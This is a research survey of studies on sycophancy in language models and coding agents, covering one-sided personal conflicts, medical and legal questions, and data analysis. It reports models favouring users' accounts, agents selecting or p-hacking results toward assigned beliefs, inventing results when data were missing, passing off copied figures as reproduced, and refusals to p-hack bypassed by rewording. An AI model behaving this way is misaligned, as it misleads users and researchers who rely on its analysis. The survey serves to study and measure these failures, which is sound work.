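The wording of a question doesn't alone settle which answer the user hopes for. Someone who asks "Is this treatment dangerous?" may be afraid that it is, in which case answering yes agrees with the slant of the question but gives the user bad news. Someone who wants a reason to refuse the treatment might ask the same question and welcome a yes.

Many of the negative questions in the medical study probably suggest an answer the patient doesn't want. One is "My doctor says X won't work for Y. What do you think?" Most patients who write that would like the doctor to be wrong. A model that always told patients what they hoped to hear would favour the treatment whichever way they asked, so its replies to opposed questions would agree more often. The fall in agreement that Yun and colleagues found therefore isn't evidence that models follow patients' hopes.

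The first version of *Cancer-Myth*, which tested older models, gives weak evidence against a bias towards patients' hopes. The models were worst at correcting false premises that no treatment exists or that a side effect is inevitable. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of them, led mainly because it did better in other categories, including underestimated risks and the belief that someone without symptoms has no disease. So it corrected some comforting mistakes more readily than some frightening ones, the opposite of what such a bias would produce. The evidence is weak because the questions in these categories differ in many ways besides the patient's hopes, and some of the medical facts may be harder.

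Expressing an emotion also differs from stating a hope. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. The warm versions made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 points more when users also expressed an emotion. The emotion came with a belief that already named an answer, so the result doesn't show whether the models would follow a hope alone.

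| Work | Missing fact | What slants the prompt | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | In part, where the trials are inconclusive | Positive or negative wording, sometimes with other people's opinions | The positive question asked twice |
| Kim and colleagues | No | A named answer, a selective reason, or both | Neutral question, except in yes-or-no tests |
| Seo and colleagues | No | A stated belief | The question alone |
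| Zhu and colleagues | No, the premise is false | A premise taken for granted | Separate questions with sound premises |
| Sathyanathan and colleagues | No | A premise, then a request to support it | Neutral question about the same claim |
| *Pushback in a Haystack* | No | A false statement within a request | A request to check the statement |

None of these six designs can separate hope from fear, because none varies what the user wants while keeping the slant the same. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) comes closer, with one prompt in which a professor is "really hoping" that a particular answer is right and another in which the professor insists that it is. Comparing the two can separate a hope from a belief, since both name the same answer and the same expert. However, the hope is the professor's, and a model might treat the user's hope differently.

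A test of the deposit case could vary the hope and the wording independently. In every version the tenant leaves out when and how she gave notice. She hopes either to get her deposit back or, having changed her mind about moving, to stay in the flat. She then asks either whether her notice was valid or whether it was invalid. These invented figures show how often a model might treat the notice as valid:

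| What she hopes | "Was my notice valid?" | "Was my notice invalid?" |
|---|---|---|
| To get her deposit back | 65% | 50% |
| To stay in the flat | 55% | 40% |

Hoping for the deposit adds 10 points and the word "valid" adds 15, and neither effect depends on the other. If researchers compared only tenants who asked about the outcome they wanted, they would find a difference of 25 points (65% against 40%) and might attribute all of it to hope. If they compared only tenants who asked about the outcome they feared, the difference would be −5 points (50% against 55%), and the model would seem to lean slightly against users' hopes.

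## Advice on ambiguous and one-sided personal situations

The tenant can probably find out when she gave notice, so asking her for the date may get an answer. Someone who asks why a friend has stopped replying can't look up the answer, because the missing fact is what the friend is thinking. The same problem arises when a user describes one side of a quarrel. Clarifying questions may draw out more of the user's account, but not the other person's, so the model either presents several explanations that fit or assumes one.

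### Explaining what someone else meant

For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 short prompts about early romance, teachers and students, the workplace, and friendships that cross a boundary. In one, a date laughed at everything the user said, then left without mentioning another meeting. Each situation had several plausible explanations, and nobody could check the other person's intentions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered every prompt once in March 2025, giving 72 replies.

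Yuan and colleagues judged that only 9 of the 72 replies (12.5%) kept the uncertainty open. The other 63 showed what they call *interpretive closure*, which means turning an unsettled situation into a more definite account of what happened, what the other person meant or what the user should do. In 20 replies the model extended the narrator's own reading, as when Gemini treated the laughter as a strong sign of interest. In 9 others it replaced the narrator's reading with a different but equally confident one. Closure could also be hedged language that still favoured one explanation, or advice that assumed one.

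The standard for keeping uncertainty open was strict, and some advice that failed it looks harmless. When one user asked whether a friend who hadn't repaid a debt had forgotten or was avoiding the subject, Gemini leaned towards one explanation and recommended a direct but gentle conversation. That advice is sensible in either case, and a conversation is probably the best way to find out. But the figures for each model imply that even fewer than 9 replies met the standard. Gemini gave advice that presupposed an explanation in all 24 of its replies and GPT-4o in 23, while 22 of Claude's 24 hedged but still favoured one explanation, so at most three replies can have avoided both faults.

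Half the prompts were in the first person and half in the third. Models extended the narrator's reading in 36% of replies to first-person prompts (13 of 36) and 19% of replies to third-person ones (7 of 36). With so few replies, this difference could be chance. It also comes entirely from the prompts about teachers and friendships, where models extended the narrator's reading in seven replies to first-person prompts and none to third-person ones. In the prompts about romance and work, they did so slightly more often in the third-person versions (7 replies against 6).

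The prompts differed in wording as well as narrator. One first-person prompt describes a cold supervisor and ends "Am I overthinking this?", while a comparable third-person prompt describes a distant teacher and ends "What might be going on?" Only the first suggests an interpretation for the model to accept or reject. One author coded all the replies, and the team presents the study as exploratory.

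The replies that reversed the narrator's reading are hard to interpret. When a student worried that a teacher "doesn't actually rate" them, Claude answered that the student was probably reading too much into it. Yuan and colleagues coded this as a reversal because it contradicts the student's fear. But the student presumably wanted to be wrong, so the reply may have pleased them as much as Gemini's pleased the person who hoped for a second date. The study tests a fact that is really missing and uses third-person prompts as a rough control, but nobody recorded which explanation each user would have welcomed.

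Yuan and colleagues argue that interpretive closure is broader than sycophancy, and their counts fit that view. Models settled on a single explanation in 16 of 36 replies to first-person prompts and in 13 of 36 replies to third-person prompts, so they did it nearly as often when the user was not involved.

### One conflict told by both parties

Researchers can detect favouritism without knowing what the absent person did or meant, by having a model judge the conflict from each side. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they were at fault. GPT-4o retold 1,591 posts from the other party's point of view, all from writers whom readers had cleared. Models read the two versions separately and answered only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). The score is the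 share of pairs in which a model cleared both narrators.

In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the retelling the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. If one of them was at fault, a model that clears both has made at least one mistake, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. The test works only if the forum's readers were right that somebody was at fault, because otherwise clearing both would be correct.

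On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

Like Buchan's agreement scores, this score can be high by chance. A model that tossed a coin would clear both narrators in 25% of pairs, more often than GPT-5 did, and blame both in another 25%. The directional shift is the share of pairs in which a model clears both narrators minus the share in which it blames both, because clearing both favours whoever is speaking and blaming both favours the absent party. A model that clears both in 22% of pairs has a shift of 20 percentage points if it blames both in 2%, but no shift if it blames both in 22%. The published scores are therefore upper limits on the shift. High scores also set a lower limit, since a model that clears both narrators in 68% of pairs can blame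 both in at most 32%, so its shift is at least 36 points.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with newer models and 1,000 of the pairs. They reached each model both through its API, the connection that developers use, and through the consumer app. They collected the app replies in April and May 2026. These are the shares of pairs in which each model cleared both narrators:

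| Model | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The API scores for ChatGPT and Claude are close to those of their predecessors, so a year of development had not obviously fixed the problem. Most studies of sycophancy use APIs, and for three of these four models, testing through the API would have made the behaviour look about half as common as it was in the app. Klem and Peters can't say which feature of the apps causes the difference, though extra instructions to be warm and supportive are one possibility. DeepSeek changed in the opposite direction, and its API score implies a shift of at least 64 points.

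Reasoning before answering may help. Wang audited the test in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model.

ELEPHANT also has a version in which models answer freely and GPT-4o judges the replies. By that measure, models accepted both narrators' framing in 76% of pairs. GPT-5 did so in 81%, although it seldom cleared both narrators when it had to give a verdict. The judge may overcount accepted framing. Klem and Peters checked it on replies to posts whose writers were at fault. It marked 52% of the replies as accepting the user's framing, while two human annotators who agreed with each other marked 30%. Cheng and colleagues had reported much closer agreement between the judge and people. One-word verdicts avoid this problem because they need no judge.

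### Believing the user or believing the story

A model could clear both narrators because it favours whoever is asking, or because it takes each account at face value. Unlike the deposit test described earlier, ELEPHANT changes the story along with the person asking, so the two versions of a conflict don't contain the same evidence. The teenager writes that their mother left for a sports bar, and the mother writes about a "much-needed night" with her coworkers. Each can leave out whatever would count against them, and a careful reader would allow for that.

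Another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggests that models clear the main character mostly because of the story itself, rather than because the main character is the user. The researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, as if about someone else. GPT-4o then cleared both main characters in 35% of pairs, compared with 40% before. The figure fell from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B and rose from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. Emotional support changed far more. The share of pairs in which the model validated both sides fell from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 4% for Llama-3.3-70B. These models gave users emotional support much more readily than strangers, but they cleared strangers about as often as users. The rewriting may not have hidden the user completely, because a model can infer that the person asking is the main character.

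*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the evidence more constant. For each of 60 disputes, such as those over an overhanging tree or a roommate's dishes, it starts with one list of facts and gives each party an account that reflects the whole list. It then measures the probability the model assigns to the answers "You" and "Them". It also compares the model's support for the same position, such as washing dishes straight after a meal, when the prompt labels it "my" opinion or "their" opinion. That comparison comes close to isolating the user's side from the story, although the prompt presents the position as an opinion, which is more than a hope.

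One-sided arguments can change a model's answers even without a personal story. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, asked five models 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion, with and without a few short arguments for one side. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "yes" to 13% of the questions without arguments and to 60% when given a paragraph of arguments for "yes". Llama 3.3 70B went from 10% to 43%. No model gave more negative answers when given the arguments, whatever the format.

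To check whether the models were responding to the content of the arguments, Cisneros-Velarde replaced them with arguments from other questions. Models then agreed less often, and he concludes that the content mattered more than sycophancy. But the swap can't fully separate the two, because it removes both the reason to say yes and any hint of which answer the user would like. A test where the user hopes for "yes" but offers no arguments would separate them.

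Still, these results fit the finding by Shapira and colleagues that models give users' assertions too much weight. The effect on the absent person is much the same whether the model sides with the user or just believes the user's account. But a hope the user expresses without asserting any facts would influence the answer only if the model sides with the user.

### When a different telling adds blame

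van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, kept each story on the same side and changed how it was told. They took 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and asked four models who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than the models' ordinary inconsistency, since three runs on the unedited post disagreed 8.3% of the time.

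Rewriting accounts in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3% of verdicts overall. Models became less likely to blame one person alone and more likely to blame everyone or no one. This can hurt the narrator, if the verdict moves from "the other party is at fault" to "everyone is at fault", or help, if it moves from "the narrator is at fault" to "no one is at fault".

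Denying fault could also make the models more likely to blame the narrator. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, given that caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", all three blamed him instead. Across all the posts, adding a sentence of this kind raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. Adding that other people had criticised the narrator raised it by 4.3 points.

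The effect of self-defence is small, but a model that followed the user's stated view would have shifted in the opposite direction. Models may treat the sentence as evidence of character, since someone who asks whether they were wrong sounds more considerate than someone who insists they weren't. This doesn't contradict the ELEPHANT results, because the edit changed the man's tone but didn't add his girlfriend's account.

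The form of the request had a much larger effect. On a set of 1,200 original and edited posts, the models blamed the narrator alone 38.2% of the time when the prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. When they received only the post, they did so 9.2% of the time and gave no verdict in about a fifth of cases. These replies tended to offer support and practical advice, perhaps because the models treated a personal story as a request for reassurance. Across all the changes to the instructions, verdicts moved from blaming the narrator to clearing the narrator 1,715 times and in the opposite direction 395 times.

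People seeking advice about a quarrel seldom ask for a one-word verdict, so tests that demand one may make models look tougher on users than they are in ordinary conversations. But a reply that doesn't mention blame isn't necessarily biased, because the user may only have wanted to know what to do next.

### Slanted advice and people's decisions

Slanted advice doesn't always push people further in the direction they were already leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how much to invest in a fund. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first spent about three minutes talking to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

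On average, 62% of the considerations that the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. Participants might have steered the conversation, so Conlon and Schwardmann also looked at the chatbot's first reply to standard opening messages, written for each of the two leanings. That reply was 23 percentage points more likely to mention a given consideration when it supported the user's leaning. This is a fair test of the effect of reversing a preference cue, but the cue is an intention rather than a hope, and most of the tasks supplied the facts needed to decide. A few involved an unknown, such as the value of a stock investment in three years.

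Despite the slant, talking to the chatbot brought people's choices closer together. Without the chatbot, the choices of participants who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The conversations narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. The chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

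The narrowing disappeared when Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more slanted. They told it to help participants feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, but the gap was still no wider than without a chatbot. Without that instruction, their chatbot was already more slanted than about three-quarters of the 102 other models they sent the same opening messages, though every one of those models also gave more supporting than opposing considerations.

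Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some slant and allow for it while still learning from the content. That should work less well when a model fills in missing facts. A participant who reads four arguments for giving generously and two against can see the imbalance, but a tenant who reads "your landlord owes you the deposit" may not realise that the model has assumed anything. The chatbot in the experiment could also offer useful facts and counterarguments, whereas in a quarrel the most important counterarguments belong to the other person, who isn't in the conversation.

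Conlon and Schwardmann warn that conflicts between people may turn out differently. They cite an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) in which participants discussed a real conflict with an AI model. Those who talked to a model made to be sycophantic were less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to one made to resist sycophancy. The sycophantic model also mentioned the other person less often and prompted users to consider that person's perspective much less often.

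### Real conversations with the other side missing

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all the conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

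In two of the patterns Anthropic describes, Claude filled in missing facts about another person. It sometimes agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when they asked it to. The second pattern is the closest thing in this evidence to a model choosing the version of an unknown fact that the user hopes for, since people who ask for signs of interest usually want to find them.

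Anthropic attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pressure from users. People pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback has about the same effect everywhere, the extra six percentage points would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a point. Most of the difference between 25% and 9% must come from something else, such as the one-sided stories themselves or how the classifier handles them.

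Anthropic used what it learned to train newer models. It had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 showed about half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6. Other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much the new training contributed.

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. A reply can do well on all four and still fill a gap in the user's favour. Suppose a woman writes that her partner ignored her all weekend and asks for help with a message to him. Claude drafts a calm, honest text about how it feels to be ignored. Claude hasn't flattered her or given way, so the classifier would probably not flag the draft. But the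 draft treats her interpretation as fact, and her partner may have been ill or tried to call.

The classifier can also make the opposite mistake and label an accurate judgment as sycophancy, for example when Claude agrees that the partner behaved badly. A grader can't tell the difference from the transcript alone. The 9% and 25% figures therefore measure how often replies looked sycophantic to a classifier that, like Claude, had only the user's side. Claude may have wrongly favoured the user more or less often than that.

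Researchers can check some of this from a single transcript. In the study of real conflicts, human annotators agreed 85% of the time on whether a reply considered the other person's perspective, and an automatic label agreed with them about as often. But a model can mention the partner's perspective and then dismiss it. For a stronger check, researchers could borrow the retelling from ELEPHANT. They could write the partner's account of the same weekend, send it to the model in a new conversation, and see whether he also gets a draft that treats his version as fact.

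## Data analysis when the choice of method is left open

Even when a user gives a model all the facts it needs, the answer can depend on how the model analyzes them. Suppose a researcher gives an AI agent a complete set of survey data and asks whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. The agent has to decide whether to count all foreign-born residents or only recent arrivals, which countries and years to include, which survey questions measure support, and which statistical model to fit. Depending on these choices, the results can suggest that immigration reduces support or increases it.

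The missing piece here is a choice of method rather than a fact about the world. The tenant gave notice on a particular date, so a model that assumes another date is mistaken. But no record could settle which countries belong in a study of immigration, and several answers may be defensible. An agent does nothing wrong by picking one of them, unless it picks the one that gives the result somebody wants.

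Researchers can measure gaps of this kind more easily than most. They can give many agents the same data and question, record every choice, and compare the answers as numbers. If they shuffle the data so that there is nothing to find, any consistent difference between two groups of agents must come from how the agents worked. The immigration question also has a human benchmark from an earlier project, in which 73 research teams analysed the same survey and reached results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau (2026) later linked these results to the teams' views on immigration.

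### Opposed beliefs and opposed conclusions

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave the immigration question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts described half the agents as scientists who wanted tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration undermines support for welfare, and the other half as scientists who wanted looser laws and believed that it does not. The researchers asked both groups for a rigorous analysis, without asking for a particular result. They did the same for questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight, with 20 agents for each belief.

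Each agent worked in ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, recorded the results, and used everything it had seen so far to plan the next ten. After the last round, it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

In the first round, agents with opposed beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between their results then grew from round to round, and it grew again when the agents chose their main finding. Miao and colleagues call the first increase "exploration" and the second "selection", and both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

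In the first round, the agents already had their beliefs but no earlier results to react to. The beliefs seem to have mattered only once the agents could see which choices led to which answers. For example, immigration mostly reduced support in models based on the total share of foreign-born residents, but tended to increase it in models based on recent flows. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents.

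The agents' notes show how this could happen. Two agents prompted with opposing beliefs about immigration found almost the same small negative effect in a simple model. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent pattern, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and planned a stricter model. Either response is reasonable by itself, but each suited the belief in the agent's prompt.

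The two groups of agents differed by 2.0 percentage points in their final estimates of how much support changes when the immigrant share rises by one point, compared with 2.8 points between human teams with opposed views. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points, so their choices can produce disagreement even when the data contain no real relationship. The gap was larger on the real data, probably because the different measures of immigration lead to conflicting estimates, which gives an agent more to choose from.

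Most of the final analyses looked sound. A different agent, OpenAI's Codex, checked them for serious errors and passed 137 of 160 (86%), with no significant difference between the two sides. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and 31 of those (78%) got a pass from most of their reviewers.

Before the review that produced those pass rates, another agent had already repaired statistical errors. Reviewers were instructed not to count an unusual but reasonable choice as a mistake. They saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 that the agent had rejected. They could establish that each conclusion was defensible, but not how the agent had reached it.

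### The same belief with little effect

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) the same question about the same survey. They ran each agent 20 times with a neutral prompt. In another 20 runs, they began the prompt by telling the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore wanted tougher immigration laws.

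The assigned belief had little effect on either the agents' estimates, which are the numbers that the statistical models produce, or their verdicts, which are what the agents conclude from those numbers. Each agent's average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, a tiny move away from the belief. The number of runs, out of 20, in which the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex.

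The verdicts are only weak evidence that beliefs have no effect. With 20 runs per prompt, a rise from 2 runs to 5 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 38. The paper's claim that the belief changed the agents' methods also has limited support. Claude Code tended to include more countries and Codex to fit more elaborate models, but none of the individual changes was statistically detectable.

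An explicit request had a much larger effect on Claude Code. A third prompt told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code then reported support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although the share of its estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. Codex reported support in 5 runs, up from 3.

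Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts to missing rules, but their figures imply that this can't be the main reason. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code stated in 11 of its 20 plans what would count as support, for instance that four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. With the request for supportive results, it did so in 8 of 20. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule ended in support, whereas at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule did when supportive results were requested. Claude Code seems to have written rules in those runs and then ignored them, since only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt.

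### Why the two results differ

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose belief | The agent's | The agent's |
| When the prompt mentions it | At the start and before every round | At the start |
| When the agent chooses its methods | Again in each round, with earlier results in view | In a written plan, before any analysis |
| Statistical models per run | 100 | About 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex |
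| Result that the researchers compare | One model that the agent chose | All its models, and a verdict |
| Comparison | Two opposed beliefs | One belief and a neutral prompt |

Both studies assigned the belief to the agent rather than having a user state it. That design choice therefore can't explain why their results differ, and neither study shows how agents respond to what a user believes or hopes.

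The number of analyses probably explains little. If an agent's results varied randomly and independently around an average and it reported the most favourable one, the reported result would be about 2.5 standard deviations from the average with 100 results, 2.3 with 53 and 1.8 with 18. By this estimate, Claude Code could have shifted its result almost as far by choosing among analyses in the second study as in the first.

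The timing of the choices probably matters more. The agents in the second study had to write a plan before running anything, and were told to follow it and not to tune the results. Their situation was close to the first round of the other experiment, where opposed beliefs also made almost no difference. So the two studies roughly agree that an assigned belief makes little difference before an agent has seen any results.

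The rule for selecting a result can also change the verdict, for example if an agent fits 50 models and bases its conclusion on the most favourable one, even though the average of all 50 stays the same. Miao and colleagues observed this kind of selection and Alizadeh and colleagues observed a change of verdict, so the two studies could have measured the same behaviour at different points.

The prompts also differed in strength. Miao and colleagues' prompts stated a belief, told agents to approach the analysis from that perspective, and told them to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible and important, although the paper describes the prompts as stating only a belief. Every round began with an instruction to recall that perspective. The other study mentioned the belief once and told agents that earlier research had found no general effect, which may have counteracted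 the belief.

The explanation remains a guess because neither team varied these features one at a time, and they used different models. Miao and colleagues did rule out one alternative, since the gap between opposed beliefs remained when they fixed in advance how agents had to measure immigration and support for welfare. Making their agents write a binding plan first would be a simple test of the role of timing.

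### Requests for a result

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant and then reporting that one. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) examined it in 640 sessions with the two agents. According to Miao and colleagues, leading prompts alone produced only modest shifts, but explicit prompting could make agents inflate their estimates. The agents sometimes refused to p-hack, but rewording the request could get around the refusal.

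In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran Claude and Qwen models 4,946 times on three questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, using prompts that ranged from sceptical to openly result-seeking. Among the 67% of runs that passed an automatic check, the share concluding that the hypothesis was true was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most result-seeking prompt than under the most sceptical one. But the most result-seeking prompt ordered the agent to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis and added "I dont care how", which means that much of the difference reflects obedience.

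A milder prompt in the same experiment comes closer to a user's hope. In it, the user says that the analysis is the last piece of evidence needed for a manuscript. Unfortunately, it also tells the agent to assume that the hypothesis is true and to expect the data to confirm it, so it can't isolate the effect of the user's stake. In any case, it was the two prompts ordering a search for support that produced lower p-values than the rest, and only for two of the three questions. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.)

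Asking for a result can lead to a false finding even when the user doesn't mind which result they get. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave newer agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test fixed in advance would be significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%. The highest rate among the four agents was 98%. An analyst would have to run about 15 independent tests and report the best one to reach 54% by chance, and about 41 to reach 88%.

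### Users with something at stake

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta staff with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by showing them to different users. The staff usually wanted the new version to do better. In "a number of sessions", the agent suggested ways to get a significant result, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings.

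Some of the staff asked for this fairly directly. One asked whether the new version had a significant effect in any seven-day period. Another said that the result would be significant without a particular date and asked whether there were valid reasons to remove it. The second request involves a missing fact as well as a choice of method, because removing the date could be right if a fault had corrupted that day's data. The agent could check the incident records for a fault. If it offered a reason without finding a fault, it would be filling the gap in the user's favour.

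Daley and colleagues give no rate for this behaviour and had no neutral control, so their account shows only that it happens in practice. It happened even though the agent could not invent a result, since ordinary code calculated every number in its standard reports and the agent only chose which calculations to run. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches of this kind and for exclusions that users add after seeing the results.

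### When the data are missing

Sometimes the data themselves are missing, so the model lacks facts and not just a prescribed method. In early trials by Bertran and colleagues, a setup error kept some agents from opening the data files, but they still wrote confident reports with invented results.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested whether agents recognise when they lack the material to reproduce a result. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a published result from the original data and code. In ten of these tasks, some of the material is missing, and the correct answer is that the result cannot be reproduced. Claude Code and Codex both gave that answer every time over three runs.

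The researchers then also gave the agents the published paper. This raised Claude Code's accuracy over all the tasks from 93.4% to 94.5%. But on the ten impossible tasks, its accuracy fell to 63.3% (11 wrong answers out of 30) and Codex's fell to 90.0% (3 out of 30). The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it.

The fact in this test is really missing, and the control is good because the only change is the addition of the paper. However, a published result is strong evidence of what the missing data would show, and no user in this comparison said they wanted the agent to confirm that result. The agents' error was to present a number they had read as one they had reproduced.

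| Work | What is missing | Sign of what someone wants | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Choice of method | Belief assigned to the agent | The opposite belief |
| Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues | Choice of method | Belief assigned to the agent, or a request for support | Neutral prompt |
| Bertran and colleagues | Choice of method | Assigned doubt or confidence, a user's manuscript, or orders to find support | Neutral prompt |
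| Gunsilius and colleagues | Choice of method | Request for a compelling finding in either direction | Data with no effects |
| Daley and colleagues | Choice of method, sometimes a fact | Real users' wishes and requests | None |
| Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues | Data or code, in ten tasks | None | The same tasks without the paper |

None of these designs changes only what the user hopes. Researchers could do that by giving an agent the same A/B test results each time, letting it choose the method of analysis, and varying only whether the user hopes the new version wins, hopes the old one wins, or has no stake in the result.

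### The m-value

A reader who sees one finished analysis can't tell whether the analyst tried 99 others. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual the reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. They call it the m-value, short for "multiverse value". It is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

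An m-value measures how often another acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result as extreme as the reported one. For example, if 20 of 1,000 acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. A p-value instead measures how often new data would give such an extreme result by chance under the same analysis.

The researchers use a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap to estimate it. They run some agents with opposed beliefs and others with no stated belief, record every model the agents fit, and discard those that fail a review. For the immigration question, the procedure left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. The estimate was negative in 71% of those analyses.

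They then compared 897 analyses by human teams with this collection. If the teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the teams' had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. One human analysis found a negative effect more than 12 standard errors from zero, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual standard. Its m-value was 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result that negative.

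A low m-value doesn't prove that someone selected the result. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, and an unusual method may be the best one. If most analysts made the same mistake, an analyst who avoided it would have a low m-value.

A high m-value doesn't rule out selection either. Suppose two agents have opposed beliefs, and one always reports a result at the 20th percentile of the collection while the other reports one at the 80th. Each report has an m-value of 0.4, which looks unremarkable, even though the agents consistently disagree. The collection also includes analyses by agents with strong beliefs, which probably spreads the results out and makes a selected result look more ordinary. Comparing agents whose prompts differ only in the belief would reveal a bias that doesn't show up in the m-value.

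### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues check for selection by rerunning the agent on random subsets of the data to see whether it chooses the same analysis more often when that analysis looks favourable. They define λ as how often the agent chooses the analysis on favourable subsets, divided by how often it chooses it overall. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. If the agent chooses the same analysis regardless of the data, λ is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

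The method assumes that the user writes the prompt without looking at the data and doesn't revise it afterwards. Meta's staff asked for new analyses because they had seen the results, and nobody can rerun their part of the search. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a way to restrain users who use a model to label data. The user publishes the prompt and settings in advance, then runs them on the first suitable model to come out afterwards. In two tests where there was no real effect, about 73% of the prompts and settings that had produced a false result on one model failed to do so on the next. This would be less useful against a user who drops an unfavourable day of data, because the remaining data would be just as favourable when analysed with the next model.

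## What models infer about a user's wishes, and how that shapes their answers

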